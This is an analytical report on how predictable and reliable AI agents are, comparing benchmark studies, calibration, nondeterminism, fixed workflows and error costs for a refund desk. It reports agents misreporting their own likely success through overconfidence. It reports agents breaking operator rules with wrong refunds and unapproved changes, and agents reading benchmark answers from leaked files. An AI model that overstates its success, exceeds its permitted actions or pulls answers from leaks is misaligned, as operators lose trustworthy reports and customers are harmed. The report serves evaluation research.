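The paper defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster could achieve within a given budget of data, time and computing power. Formally, this is the minimum of E[S(p̂, v)], where p̂ is the forecast, v is the actual result and S is a penalty such as the squared error. A system can therefore become more predictable without changing, if someone finds a better way to forecast it. Some error may remain however good the forecaster is. For example, if an event's true probability is 70%, the best forecast is 70%, and its average squared error is 0.21.

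On the ten tasks, the erratic agent has an unpredictability of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), because the best possible forecast is 60% on every run. The steady agent has an unpredictability of 0 for a forecaster who has seen it attempt the same tasks. To predict its failures on new tasks, though, a forecaster needs to know what those failures have in common. If they have nothing in common, the steady agent is just as hard to forecast as the erratic one. High consistency in tests therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can foresee the agent's failures with next month's customers.

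*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* considers three kinds of forecaster: people, the system itself and a second model. It reports research showing that people's judgements of how hard a question is predict where language models fail, but people use those judgements poorly when they have to spot wrong answers. A clerk's sense that a case looks easy may therefore be more useful if the shop records it and compares it with the results than if the clerk relies on it alone.

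An assessor is a second model trained to predict whether the first will succeed. In a 2022 study, Zhou and colleagues built one for GPT-3 on data-reformatting tasks, using features of each task and of the version of GPT-3. For the largest version, the assessor's predictions had an average squared error of 0.125, slightly worse than the 0.096 from GPT-3's own confidence. But the assessor didn't need GPT-3 to run first, so it could reject tasks before GPT-3 attempted them. Rejecting tasks with less than a 1% predicted chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining tasks rose from 55% to 69%. These figures imply that about a fifth of the tasks were rejected and would have to be done another way.

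Later projects try to make such forecasts easier to compare and to extend to unfamiliar tasks. *PredictaBoard* (2025) scores each language model together with an assessor, so a pair's score can improve because the model becomes more predictable or because the assessor forecasts better. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks on 18 scales of difficulty and uses the ratings to forecast success on untried tasks. A shop could use an assessor and its own records to define the cases in which the agent succeeds often enough and the forecasts are accurate enough, and leave the rest to the clerk.

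As with consistency, an agent that always fails gets a perfect predictability score, since anyone can forecast its next result. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends judging predictability and success together. It also warns that making a system simple doesn't necessarily make its failures easy to foresee. A program that approves every refund claim is simple, and anyone can predict its next decision. But to predict which approvals will be mistakes, someone would have to identify the false claims, which is the task the program was meant to do.

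## Whether weaker models behave more predictably

Tests have found weaker language models more predictable than stronger ones in only some respects, although people who prefer simpler agents often assume that a weaker model behaves more predictably even with the same scaffold and permissions. Weaker models repeat their steps about as consistently as stronger ones, and more consistently on some tasks, but much of their consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time. They also overstate their chances of success by a wider margin and break more rules.

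### Fifteen models on the same tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test, and 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. People can answer most GAIA questions, but an agent may need to browse the web, read files and run code. Within each benchmark, every model used the same scaffold, so differences in scores shouldn't come from better tools.

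The researchers ran each task five times to measure consistency. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users (one version of a question about population ends "latest census pls"). In other runs they changed data formats or made tools fail. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the record for rules the agent had broken.

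The study's overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, gives exact scores for every agent. The table below sorts the agents by accuracy and averages their scores in groups of five, combining both benchmarks.

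| Average score | Five most accurate | Middle five | Five least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 56% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Same order of actions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Steady use of resources | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Calibration | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Discrimination | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
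| Compliance with rules | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Overall reliability is 0.73 in the least accurate group of agents and 0.85 in the most accurate. About 70% of that difference comes from the Brier score, which tends to rise with accuracy. The rest of the score had less room to improve, since even the least accurate agents average 0.90 for robustness. The slow rise in reliability therefore partly results from how the researchers built the score.

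"Weaker" can mean small, old or inaccurate, and these don't always coincide. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an efficient model, built for speed and low cost, but it is also the newest of the 15 in the study. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, though they group the models as efficient, frontier or reasoning, which is only a rough guide to size.

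### Consistent success and consistent failure

The four most accurate agents have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. The least accurate agent comes fifth with 0.80, although it completes only 17% of its tasks. An agent that completes about half of its tasks has the lowest score, 0.55. This is roughly the pattern to expect mathematically, because an agent that nearly always fails has few successes to make its outcomes inconsistent.

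The separate results for τ-bench show the difference more clearly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages cover a small model from March 2024 and two much stronger ones from December 2025 and April 2026. Every accuracy on these pages is a whole number of successes out of 78, which fits three runs of each of 26 tasks rather than the five runs the paper describes. Assuming three runs, we can use the accuracy and consistency scores to estimate roughly how many tasks each agent always completed.

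| Result on 26 tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks always completed | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks always failed | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

A difference of two tasks with mixed results is far too small to show that GPT-5.5 is more consistent than Claude 3 Haiku. But a shop could give GPT-5.5 the 18 or 19 tasks that it always completed, and could safely give Claude 3 Haiku three at most, even though Claude 3 Haiku's record is almost as steady.

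Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can find more ways to solve a problem. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from other explanations, such as differences in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The researchers set temperature to zero wherever they could, but the six reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't let users change it, so they ran on their suppliers' default settings. Some of the weaker models' steadiness may therefore come from the temperature setting.

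Citations of this study should use the final version, because the preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with a mixed result. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored no better than one that succeeded three times in five. The corrected scores are 0.36 and 0.04. Princeton also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test machine or from copies on the web, and blocked both routes. Those leaks could have affected consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that looks up the same answer on every run gets the same result.

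### Steps and costs

The best evidence that weaker models behave more predictably comes from the GAIA benchmark. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the three agents with the highest overall consistency completed 35%, 20% and 28% of their tasks, while the agent in fourth place completed 72%. The first and fourth agents had the same outcome consistency, 0.70, but the first scored 0.72 for repeating the order of its actions and the fourth scored 0.54, so an auditor would find the weaker agent's logs easier to compare.

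A low-accuracy agent in this ranking does not necessarily use a small model. The first-place agent is probably OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, because an older version of Princeton's *Agent* page for o1 lists the same accuracy and consistency on one benchmark.

On τ-bench, the three models in the last table show the opposite pattern. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.61 for the order of its actions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.75 and GPT-5.5 about 0.82. The stronger models also varied less in time and cost. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a weaker model can order its actions less consistently and also get worse results.

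An agent's consistency seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the strength of the model. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and its τ-bench results together put the model's overall consistency at 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. That gap of 0.23 is more than four times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of agents. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's small set of tools leaves fewer ways to proceed, whereas an agent answering a GAIA question can go anywhere on the web. Handling refunds is much more like τ-bench, so a shop has little reason to expect a weaker model to take more consistent steps.

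Costs are a partial exception. On GAIA's harder questions, most models' running time and cost were less predictable, and Claude and Gemini models in particular took many more actions. A model that gave up sooner would have steadier costs but leave more questions unanswered.

### Whether an agent knows that it will fail

Weaker models do worst on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. The five least accurate agents average 0.54, and the five most accurate average 0.86. Stronger models could be better at estimating their own accuracy, or they could make claims as confidently as weaker ones and be right more often.

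The τ-bench figures mostly support the second explanation. Rabanser and colleagues report that all the agents were overconfident on that benchmark. If an agent is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 67 points | 88% |
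| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 27 points | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 11 points | 90% |

The three models reported nearly the same confidence, but the more capable ones were more accurate, so their confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku reported 88% confidence but got most of its cases wrong, which would mislead a clerk who relied on that figure. The shop could fix much of the problem by ignoring the model's reported confidence and using its past success rate instead.

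Records of past success rates would make Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 equally easy to forecast, because one succeeds about as often as the other fails. Someone who always forecast a 20.5% chance of success for Claude 3 Haiku and 79.5% for GPT-5.5 would have an average squared error of 0.163 for each. Using each model's own confidence as the forecast gives an error of 0.156 for GPT-5.5, which is barely better, and 0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is much worse.

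Some newer models seem to estimate their own success differently. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude models were the best calibrated, and on GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently underestimated its success. Training may therefore be able to change a model's stated confidence separately from its ability.

Discrimination, which measures whether confidence separates successes from failures, improved much less. On τ-bench it has generally risen in recent models, from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but on GAIA it has stayed level or fallen. The most accurate agent in the study, at 80%, ties for the lowest combined discrimination score, 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the efficient models, was among the best on GAIA at giving low confidence to its wrong answers.

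A shop can't tell from a model's size or accuracy whether the model will warn a clerk about likely mistakes. It has to test each candidate on the shop's own refund cases and check whether the low-confidence ones contain most of the mistakes.

### Rewordings, faults and broken rules

Stronger models coped slightly better with reworded requests, but the differences between individual models were larger than those between groups. An agent that completed only half of its tasks had the highest score, 0.96, and one with similar accuracy had the lowest, 0.76. Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline agent that slightly misreads a request may still take the right action because it has few tools, whereas a web-browsing agent may start an entirely different search.

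The test of tool failures was probably too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. It made 20% of calls fail, but the published pseudocode then retries each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent faces a lasting failure in about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls would meet one in roughly a fifth of its runs. Near-perfect scores on this test therefore don't show that a weak model can work around a long outage, such as a courier service being down all morning.

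The models differed much more in compliance. On τ-bench, the agents had to verify the customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, make only changes the customer had approved and refuse exceptions to the airline's policy. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 conversations, GPT-5.2 in four and GPT-5.5 in five. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

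When the stronger models did break a rule, the violation was on average nearly as serious as Claude 3 Haiku's. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Average severity was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.63 for GPT-5.2 and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. All three averages lie between medium and high, although Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations in the study as low to moderate. Multiplying frequency by severity gives an average harm per conversation of 0.45 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.04 for GPT-5.5.

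These figures rely on GPT-4o to identify violations, and it makes mistakes. But it would have to misjudge dozens of conversations to close a gap between 50 and five. A company that picks a weaker model to get an agent that follows its rules is likely to get one that breaks them more often, unless ordinary code enforces the rules.

### Small models that repeat themselves exactly

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) makes the much bolder claim that banks should do all regulated work with models of seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size), because larger models don't repeat their answers reliably. Khatchadourian and Franco both work at IBM, which makes one of the two small models they recommend.

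Five models each did three financial tasks 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at temperature 0.2, for 480 runs in all. The tasks were answering questions from companies' annual reports, writing a client summary in a fixed format and turning a question into a database query. Two outputs counted as identical only if their text matched exactly.

| Identical outputs in 16 runs | Questions, temperature 0 | Questions, temperature 0.2 | Summaries, temperature 0 | Queries, temperature 0 |
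|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Granite 3 8B | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Mistral Medium | 9 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At temperature zero, the two smallest models were perfectly repeatable, while the largest, GPT-OSS, was 12.5% repeatable on every task. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the statistical test can't show that size is the reason, because GPT-OSS is the only model of its size in the study.

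Model size explains the middle of the table poorly. Llama has ten times as many parameters as Qwen, yet it matched Qwen exactly on summaries and queries. Mistral Medium was less consistent than Llama, although Khatchadourian and Franco place both in a tier of 40 to 70 billion parameters, which would make Mistral Medium no larger than Llama. They conclude in a note under one of their tables that architecture matters more than scale.

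Qwen ran on a local machine using Ollama, while the other four models ran on IBM's cloud service. Granite's perfect score shows the cloud service could return identical text for at least one model, but it may not have handled all four in the same way. GPT-OSS produced more identical queries at temperature 0.2 (five) than at zero (two), although added randomness should reduce agreement. With so few runs, this may be luck, or something other than temperature may have caused most of the model's variation.

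Sixteen runs are also too few to show that a small model always repeats itself. A model whose output differed one time in ten would still produce 16 identical outputs about 19% of the time.

The study measured repeatability, not correctness, as Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge. A model that misquoted a bank's revenue in the same words every time would earn a perfect score. They also define a measure that counts only changes in numbers and citations, but their tiers depend on whether the text matches exactly.

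A team that needs repeatable output should probably narrow the task and check the settings before it gives up a stronger model. In these tests, raising Qwen's temperature from zero to 0.2 cut its identical answers from 16 to nine, the same number as Llama at that temperature. Four of the five models wrote identical database queries every time, even at the higher temperature.

### Why a large model varies at temperature zero

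At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token (a word or part of a word), so the same request should produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why it usually doesn't and shows how to make the output repeatable.

Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

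A server that runs a language model handles many customers' requests together in a batch. When the server is quiet, the batch is small, and the software divides the arithmetic differently among the chip's processors to keep them all busy. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the totals very slightly. The change seldom matters, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text can then differ too. The output therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the customer cannot see or control.

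Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The engineers then rewrote the software so that it always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This is strong evidence against size as the cause, because the model has nearly twice as many parameters as GPT-OSS 120B. Khatchadourian and Franco cite this work but conclude that variation in very large models is "an emergent property of model architecture". They didn't run GPT-OSS with the modified software, so they can't rule out that the same fix would have worked.

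The repair slows the server. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter model, a server took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 requests with standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the new software, which the engineers had not fully optimised. A company also has to control the server to use the repair. If it rents a model from a supplier, it has to accept the way the supplier groups requests.

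Small models have an advantage in repeatability because a shop can afford to run one on its own machine, fix the software version and process one message at a time, so that the batch never changes. The same method would work for a large model, but the hardware would cost far more. That setup may provide all the repeatability an engineer needs for design A's classifier. Design C, which chooses its own steps, also reads courier pages and order records that change from hour to hour, so it can act differently on the same message even if its model is deterministic.

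## What fixed workflows gain in reliability and lose in ability

A company can also keep its model and restrict the system around it. For the refund desk, that means moving from design C, where the model picks its own steps, to design B, where code fixes them. Several research teams have tried this kind of change with the same model. Fixed steps worked best on jobs with a written procedure, while agents that chose their own steps were best at recovering from errors and at some jobs that needed judgement.

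### Fixed steps for two routine tasks

Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, ran two small tasks on two fairly small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B. In one, the agent calculated the expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had deliberately invalid data. In the other, it sorted ten contract clauses into categories by looking for keywords in a fixed order of priority. Both tasks had the same four steps: load the data, check it, do the calculation or sorting, and write a report.

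The baseline agent chose its own tools. The "harness", Dhage's term for a controlling scaffold, fixed the order of the steps and made the model call one specified tool at each. Code checked the form of every result before the next step and stopped the run after a limited number of failed retries. In a later version, the model also had to write a plan listing its steps and tools before it could call any tool. If the plan didn't match the permitted order, the model had to rewrite it.

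Dhage ran each combination 100 times and counted how many runs had exactly the same record as the most common one.

| Runs with the most common record | Free agent | Harness | Harness with plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first harness made the contract task less repeatable with both models. Dhage traced this to the wording of the plans. Successful runs had almost the same tools, steps and final answer, with or without the harness. But the record also included a plan in the model's own words, which the first harness didn't restrict. A run whose plan said "load_document" therefore didn't match one that said "Load Document".

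The plan check removed this variation almost by definition, because only one order of steps could pass and the software then recorded a standard version of the plan instead of the model's wording. The rise from 38% to 100% is therefore very weak evidence that the agent behaved more consistently. Qwen reached only 98% on the loans because in two runs it never called a required tool, although Dhage claims in the abstract that all four combinations reached 100%.

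Success rates had little room to improve, since they were already between 97% and 100% for the free agent and the first harness. With the plan check, they were between 98% and 100%. The final version used about 16% fewer tokens than the free agent. It was 14% to 25% faster with Qwen but 41% to 47% slower with Gemma, possibly because Gemma had to rewrite more of its plans.

These tasks resemble only the most routine production work, such as preparing a monthly report from tidy records. Each has one correct path, and a programmer could probably do both without a language model. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly reports that software built to write workflows automatically produced Python programs with no model calls for three of the test tasks. Dhage accepts that the results from the two tasks may not apply to work that branches or needs judgement, as many refund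 requests do.

### Turning written procedures into workflows

In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 488 cases from 11 kinds of work, including customer service, medical referrals and the handling of dangerous goods. Each kind of work had a written procedure. In one version of the test, the model read the whole procedure and followed it. In the other, a program called ARTIC converted the procedure into a workflow. A model still carried out each step, but it saw only the information needed for that step, and explicit conditions determined which step came next.

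In one of the medical procedures, a patient qualifies for complex care if the risk score is high or if the patient has recently needed acute care. A model reading a long procedure may treat that "or" as an "and", or give too much weight to a doctor's request for a different programme. ARTIC's workflow can help prevent these errors because it calculates the risk score in one step and checks eligibility in another, which doesn't receive the doctor's request.

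| Average share of cases resolved | Model reads the procedure | ARTIC workflow |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46% | 82% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60% | 85% |

The workflow was also much more consistent. On the medical cases, the chance of succeeding ten times in a row was about 72% with the workflow and 16% without it. Xu and colleagues ran those cases with six models, which resolved 28% to 60% of them from the text and 72% to 88% with the workflow. The worst model with the workflow did better than the best model without it, so the structure mattered more than the choice of model on this job.

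These tests favour workflows because an agent passes only if it follows the prescribed procedure and reaches the right decision. That is a reasonable standard for a hospital, but an agent that uses a better procedure would fail.

*StructureClaw* (2026) reports an even larger gain in structural engineering. Across nine models, a structured workflow raised the success rate from 22.0% to 82.9%, and the share of scenarios in which all three attempts succeeded from 14.0% to 67.3%. Without the workflow, the agents produced a model of the structure in 87% of attempts, but it passed a strict accuracy test in only 25%. Checking only that a model existed would have badly overestimated these agents. The two versions also differed in the guidance they gave and the checks they made, so fixed steps may account for only part of the gain.

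### When free agents did better

Workflows also did clearly worse than models in some of Xu and colleagues' tests. They had a coding agent turn each procedure into a Python program that could call a model where necessary. On the medical cases, these programs resolved only 8% to 12%, while models that simply read the procedure resolved 36% to 48%. Xu and colleagues found that the programs often relied on keyword matching, which worked very well for simple rules and poorly for complicated ones. Programs written the same way resolved every patient-intake case. A workflow can therefore fail on most cases if its author misjudges what the work requires.

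On warehouse inspection, all three models did worse with ARTIC's own workflow than when they read the procedure. Qwen3 235B resolved 80% of the cases from the text and the other two models resolved 52% and 58%, but all three resolved exactly 50% with the workflow. Xu and colleagues attribute low scores in this area to the need for judgement, but that doesn't explain why Qwen did so much better without the workflow. The identical scores suggest that the workflow itself was the obstacle, perhaps because it left out something the models needed.

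Fixed rules also did worse at recovering from errors. *CAX-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that automates engineering simulations and compares three ways of handling failures.

| Response to errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Fixed rules | 77% |
| The model decides | 93% |

The rules added 8 percentage points and the model added about 23. We would expect this if the designers could write rules only for errors they had thought of, while the model could read an unfamiliar error message and try something else.

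Agents that could decide how to proceed also outperformed a fixed procedure in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), which compared ways of repairing the code behind published research. The fixed procedure sent the problem to Qwen3-Coder in a set of prepared prompts. The two agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, used the same model, and both consistently repaired more of the code.

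More freedom doesn't always help, though. *ControlScope* (2026) tested whether it helps to let a system revise its workflow partway through a task. The system solved 13 of 20 tasks with its original workflow, 15 or 16 when a model that reasoned at length could revise it, and between 10 and 13 when the reviewer was faster and didn't reason at length. Twenty tasks are too few to measure the gain precisely, but the results suggest that letting a model change the workflow is useful only if the model can tell when the workflow is wrong.

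### Fixed procedures for repairing software

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Agentless* whether fixing bugs required autonomous agents. Their program took a model through a fixed series of steps, so the model never chose what to do next. The model received a bug report and a list of the project's files, and picked out suspicious files, then functions, then lines. It then wrote 40 possible repairs, and ordinary code tested them and selected one.

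Agentless, which takes GPT-4o through a set sequence of steps, fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark made from real bug reports, at an average cost of $0.70 per bug. That was the best result of any open-source tool at the time. Two open-source agents that used the same model, AutoCodeRover-v2 and Moatless, fixed 92 and 74. But the best commercial system fixed 129, and MentatBot, a commercial agent that also used GPT-4o, fixed 114, so a set sequence of steps was not the best available way to use that model.

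Checking the repairs contributed a lot to this result. When the program chose among 40 repairs for each bug by majority vote alone, it fixed 77 bugs. Running the project's existing tests raised that to 81, and adding tests that the model wrote to reproduce each bug raised it to 96. For 126 of the bugs, at least one of the 40 repairs was correct, so a perfect way of choosing would have fixed 30 more. The model wrote 213 tests that seemed to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of them passed once the bug was correctly repaired.

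*PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless can't reconsider where the bug is if all of its repairs fail the tests. An agent can use a failed test as a clue and search elsewhere. The fixed procedure is still useful for research, though. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a model with a simplified version of Agentless, partly because fixed steps let the training focus on writing repairs.

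### Simple code and restricted behaviour

Some newer coding agents are simple in a different way. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compares Agentless with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes another.

An engineer could understand that loop quickly but would learn very little from it about what the agent will do. The agent can read files, run tests, install software or delete a folder, in any order, as long as the computer allows it. Agentless needs more code to search files, collect repairs and choose between them, but its model only answers prepared questions, such as which of these files probably contains the bug.

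A short scaffold has less hand-built structure to go out of date, while restricted behaviour gives testers fewer paths to cover. Neither guarantees tight permissions. For example, Agentless runs tests that the model writes, and a harmful test could do damage unless it runs in an isolated environment.

The distinction matters when someone recommends a "simple" agent for the refund desk. Connecting a strong model to a command line and the order database would take very little code, but the resulting agent would be harder to test than design C, which at least has a fixed list of tools. Success at coding may also not transfer to refund work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) concludes from simulations that coding agents don't yet generalize to complex business processes, and that specialised tools and guardrails will remain important in the near term, though it warns that each guardrail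 fixes only one kind of failure.

### Dividing a job between agents

A company can also add structure by splitting a job between several agents, each free to choose its own steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led from Google. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows average success rates for single agents and two kinds of team.

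| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |

Teams of agents helped with financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the item in three turns. A team split these steps among separate agents, then used much of its budget on messages between them. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

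Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks, but this threshold is a rough guide at best. Adding a coordinator worsened results on command-line tasks, even though single agents completed only 34% of them. The term in the statistical model that produces the threshold was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for results from the same benchmark being related. Kahn (2025), in *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work*, reported the threshold from an earlier version of the study, with only 180 experiments and four benchmarks.

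Kim and colleagues report that teams without communication amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of failed tasks. Teams without communication failed 63% of their tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents. Teams with a coordinator failed 54%.

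The steps in a refund mostly have to happen in order, because the shop has to know what happened to the kettle before it can apply its policy or pay. Splitting the courier records, policy and payment among three agents would probably add messages between them with little benefit.

### Which tasks suit a workflow

Fixed steps are most attractive when the procedure and the systems it uses rarely change. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary script with an agent on a real laboratory website in Brazil. Both had to download breast-scan reports for the same 69 patients, twice, a week apart. The script used no language model, so it differed from the agent in more than the freedom to choose steps.

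| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The script's errors were also easier to fix. Its wrong downloads came from reading the wrong part of the page, and once the engineers corrected that, they saw no more such errors. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and the researchers don't know why. But the website's layout stayed the same throughout, so the trial didn't test the agent's main supposed advantage. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and a stronger one might have missed fewer reports.

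Exceptions are a smaller problem for a workflow if its designers already know most of them. To estimate how often new ones will appear, the shop can group the clerk's last 500 cases by the sequence of steps she took. The share of cases whose sequence appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next case will need a sequence not in the sample. If there are 15 such cases, about 3% of new requests will be unfamiliar, and a workflow can pass those to the clerk. If there are 100, about a fifth will be unfamiliar, and the shop would need either a more flexible agent or a lot of the clerk's time. The estimate fails if next year's requests are unlike last year's.

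Checks that are easy to run help both fixed workflows and free agents, as tests do in software repair. They matter more for a free agent because nobody has approved its steps in advance. If design C finds that a customer paid twice, code can confirm this from the payment records before any money moves, so the shop risks little by letting the model investigate. Extra steps may also help the model judge whether a kettle arrived cracked, but the shop has no record to check that judgment against.

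## When a foreseeable failure is worth more than a higher success rate

A workflow that passes unfamiliar requests to a clerk finishes fewer cases than an agent that attempts every one. The workflow can still be cheaper to run, because an unnoticed wrong refund may cost much more than the few minutes the clerk spends on each case.

### The price of an unnoticed error

A hypothetical retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a month. A simple agent completes 800 of them correctly and hands the other 200 to staff at $5 each, which costs $1,000. A more capable agent attempts all 1,000 and gets 950 right. Nobody notices its 50 errors at the time, and they cost the retailer an average of L dollars each, or 50L dollars in total.

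The two agents cost the same when L, the average cost of an error, is $20. The capable agent is cheaper when L is below that, and the simple agent is cheaper when L is above it, even though it completes 150 fewer requests. Without any agent, staff would cost $5,000 a month, so the capable agent costs more than using no agent once L exceeds $100.

The difference between real agents is seldom this clear. The capable agent may recognise some of its failures and flag them for staff, and the simple agent may make errors that nobody notices.

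| | Simple agent's cost | Capable agent's cost | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1,000 | 50L | $20 |
| The capable agent flags half its failures | $1,000 | $125 + 25L | $35 |
| The simple agent makes 10 unnoticed errors among its 800 | $1,000 + 10L | 50L | $25 |
| Both changes | $1,000 + 10L | $125 + 25L | about $58 |

In each row, the break-even is the extra staff cost of the simple agent divided by the number of unnoticed errors it avoids.

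The retailer could also pay someone to check everything the capable agent does. At $1 a check, plus $5 to fix each of the 50 errors, this costs $1,250, which is more than the simple agent's $1,000 however expensive errors are. But if the simple agent makes ten unnoticed errors, it is never cheaper than both alternatives. All three arrangements cost $1,250 at L = $25. Below that, the capable agent is cheapest without checks, and above it, with them.

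The ranking assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only four errors in five, the checked agent costs $1,200 + 10L, which is always $200 more than the simple agent. The simple agent is then the cheapest option whenever an error costs more than $25.

### What the result depends on

The calculation also assumes that the simple agent can tell which 200 requests to hand over. If it attempted them and failed unnoticed, it would make 200 errors, compared with the capable agent's 50, and would cost more at any L. A capable agent that flagged all 50 of its failures, and nothing else, would cost only $250. The simple agent's advantage therefore depends on recognising its failures in time, which a capable agent may also be able to do.

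False alarms reduce the value of flags, which is why discrimination matters so much for handovers. If the capable agent flags 25 of its failures along with 100 requests it got right, staff handle 125 cases for $625. The break-even falls from $35 to $15, which is lower than if the agent had flagged nothing. Only one flag in five marks a real error, so handing over the flagged cases saves money only if an error costs more than $25.

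An average can also hide one very expensive mistake. If 49 errors cost $5 each and one costs $1,000, the total is $1,245, and the retailer would have done better with the simple agent. Capping payments might therefore save more money than changing agents.

A customer whose valid claim the agent refused will often complain, but one who received too much probably won't. If 30 of the 50 errors are wrongful refusals and all of those customers complain, staff can correct them for $150. That leaves 20 unnoticed errors and raises the break-even to $42.50. This calculation excludes the customers' annoyance and those who give up without complaining.

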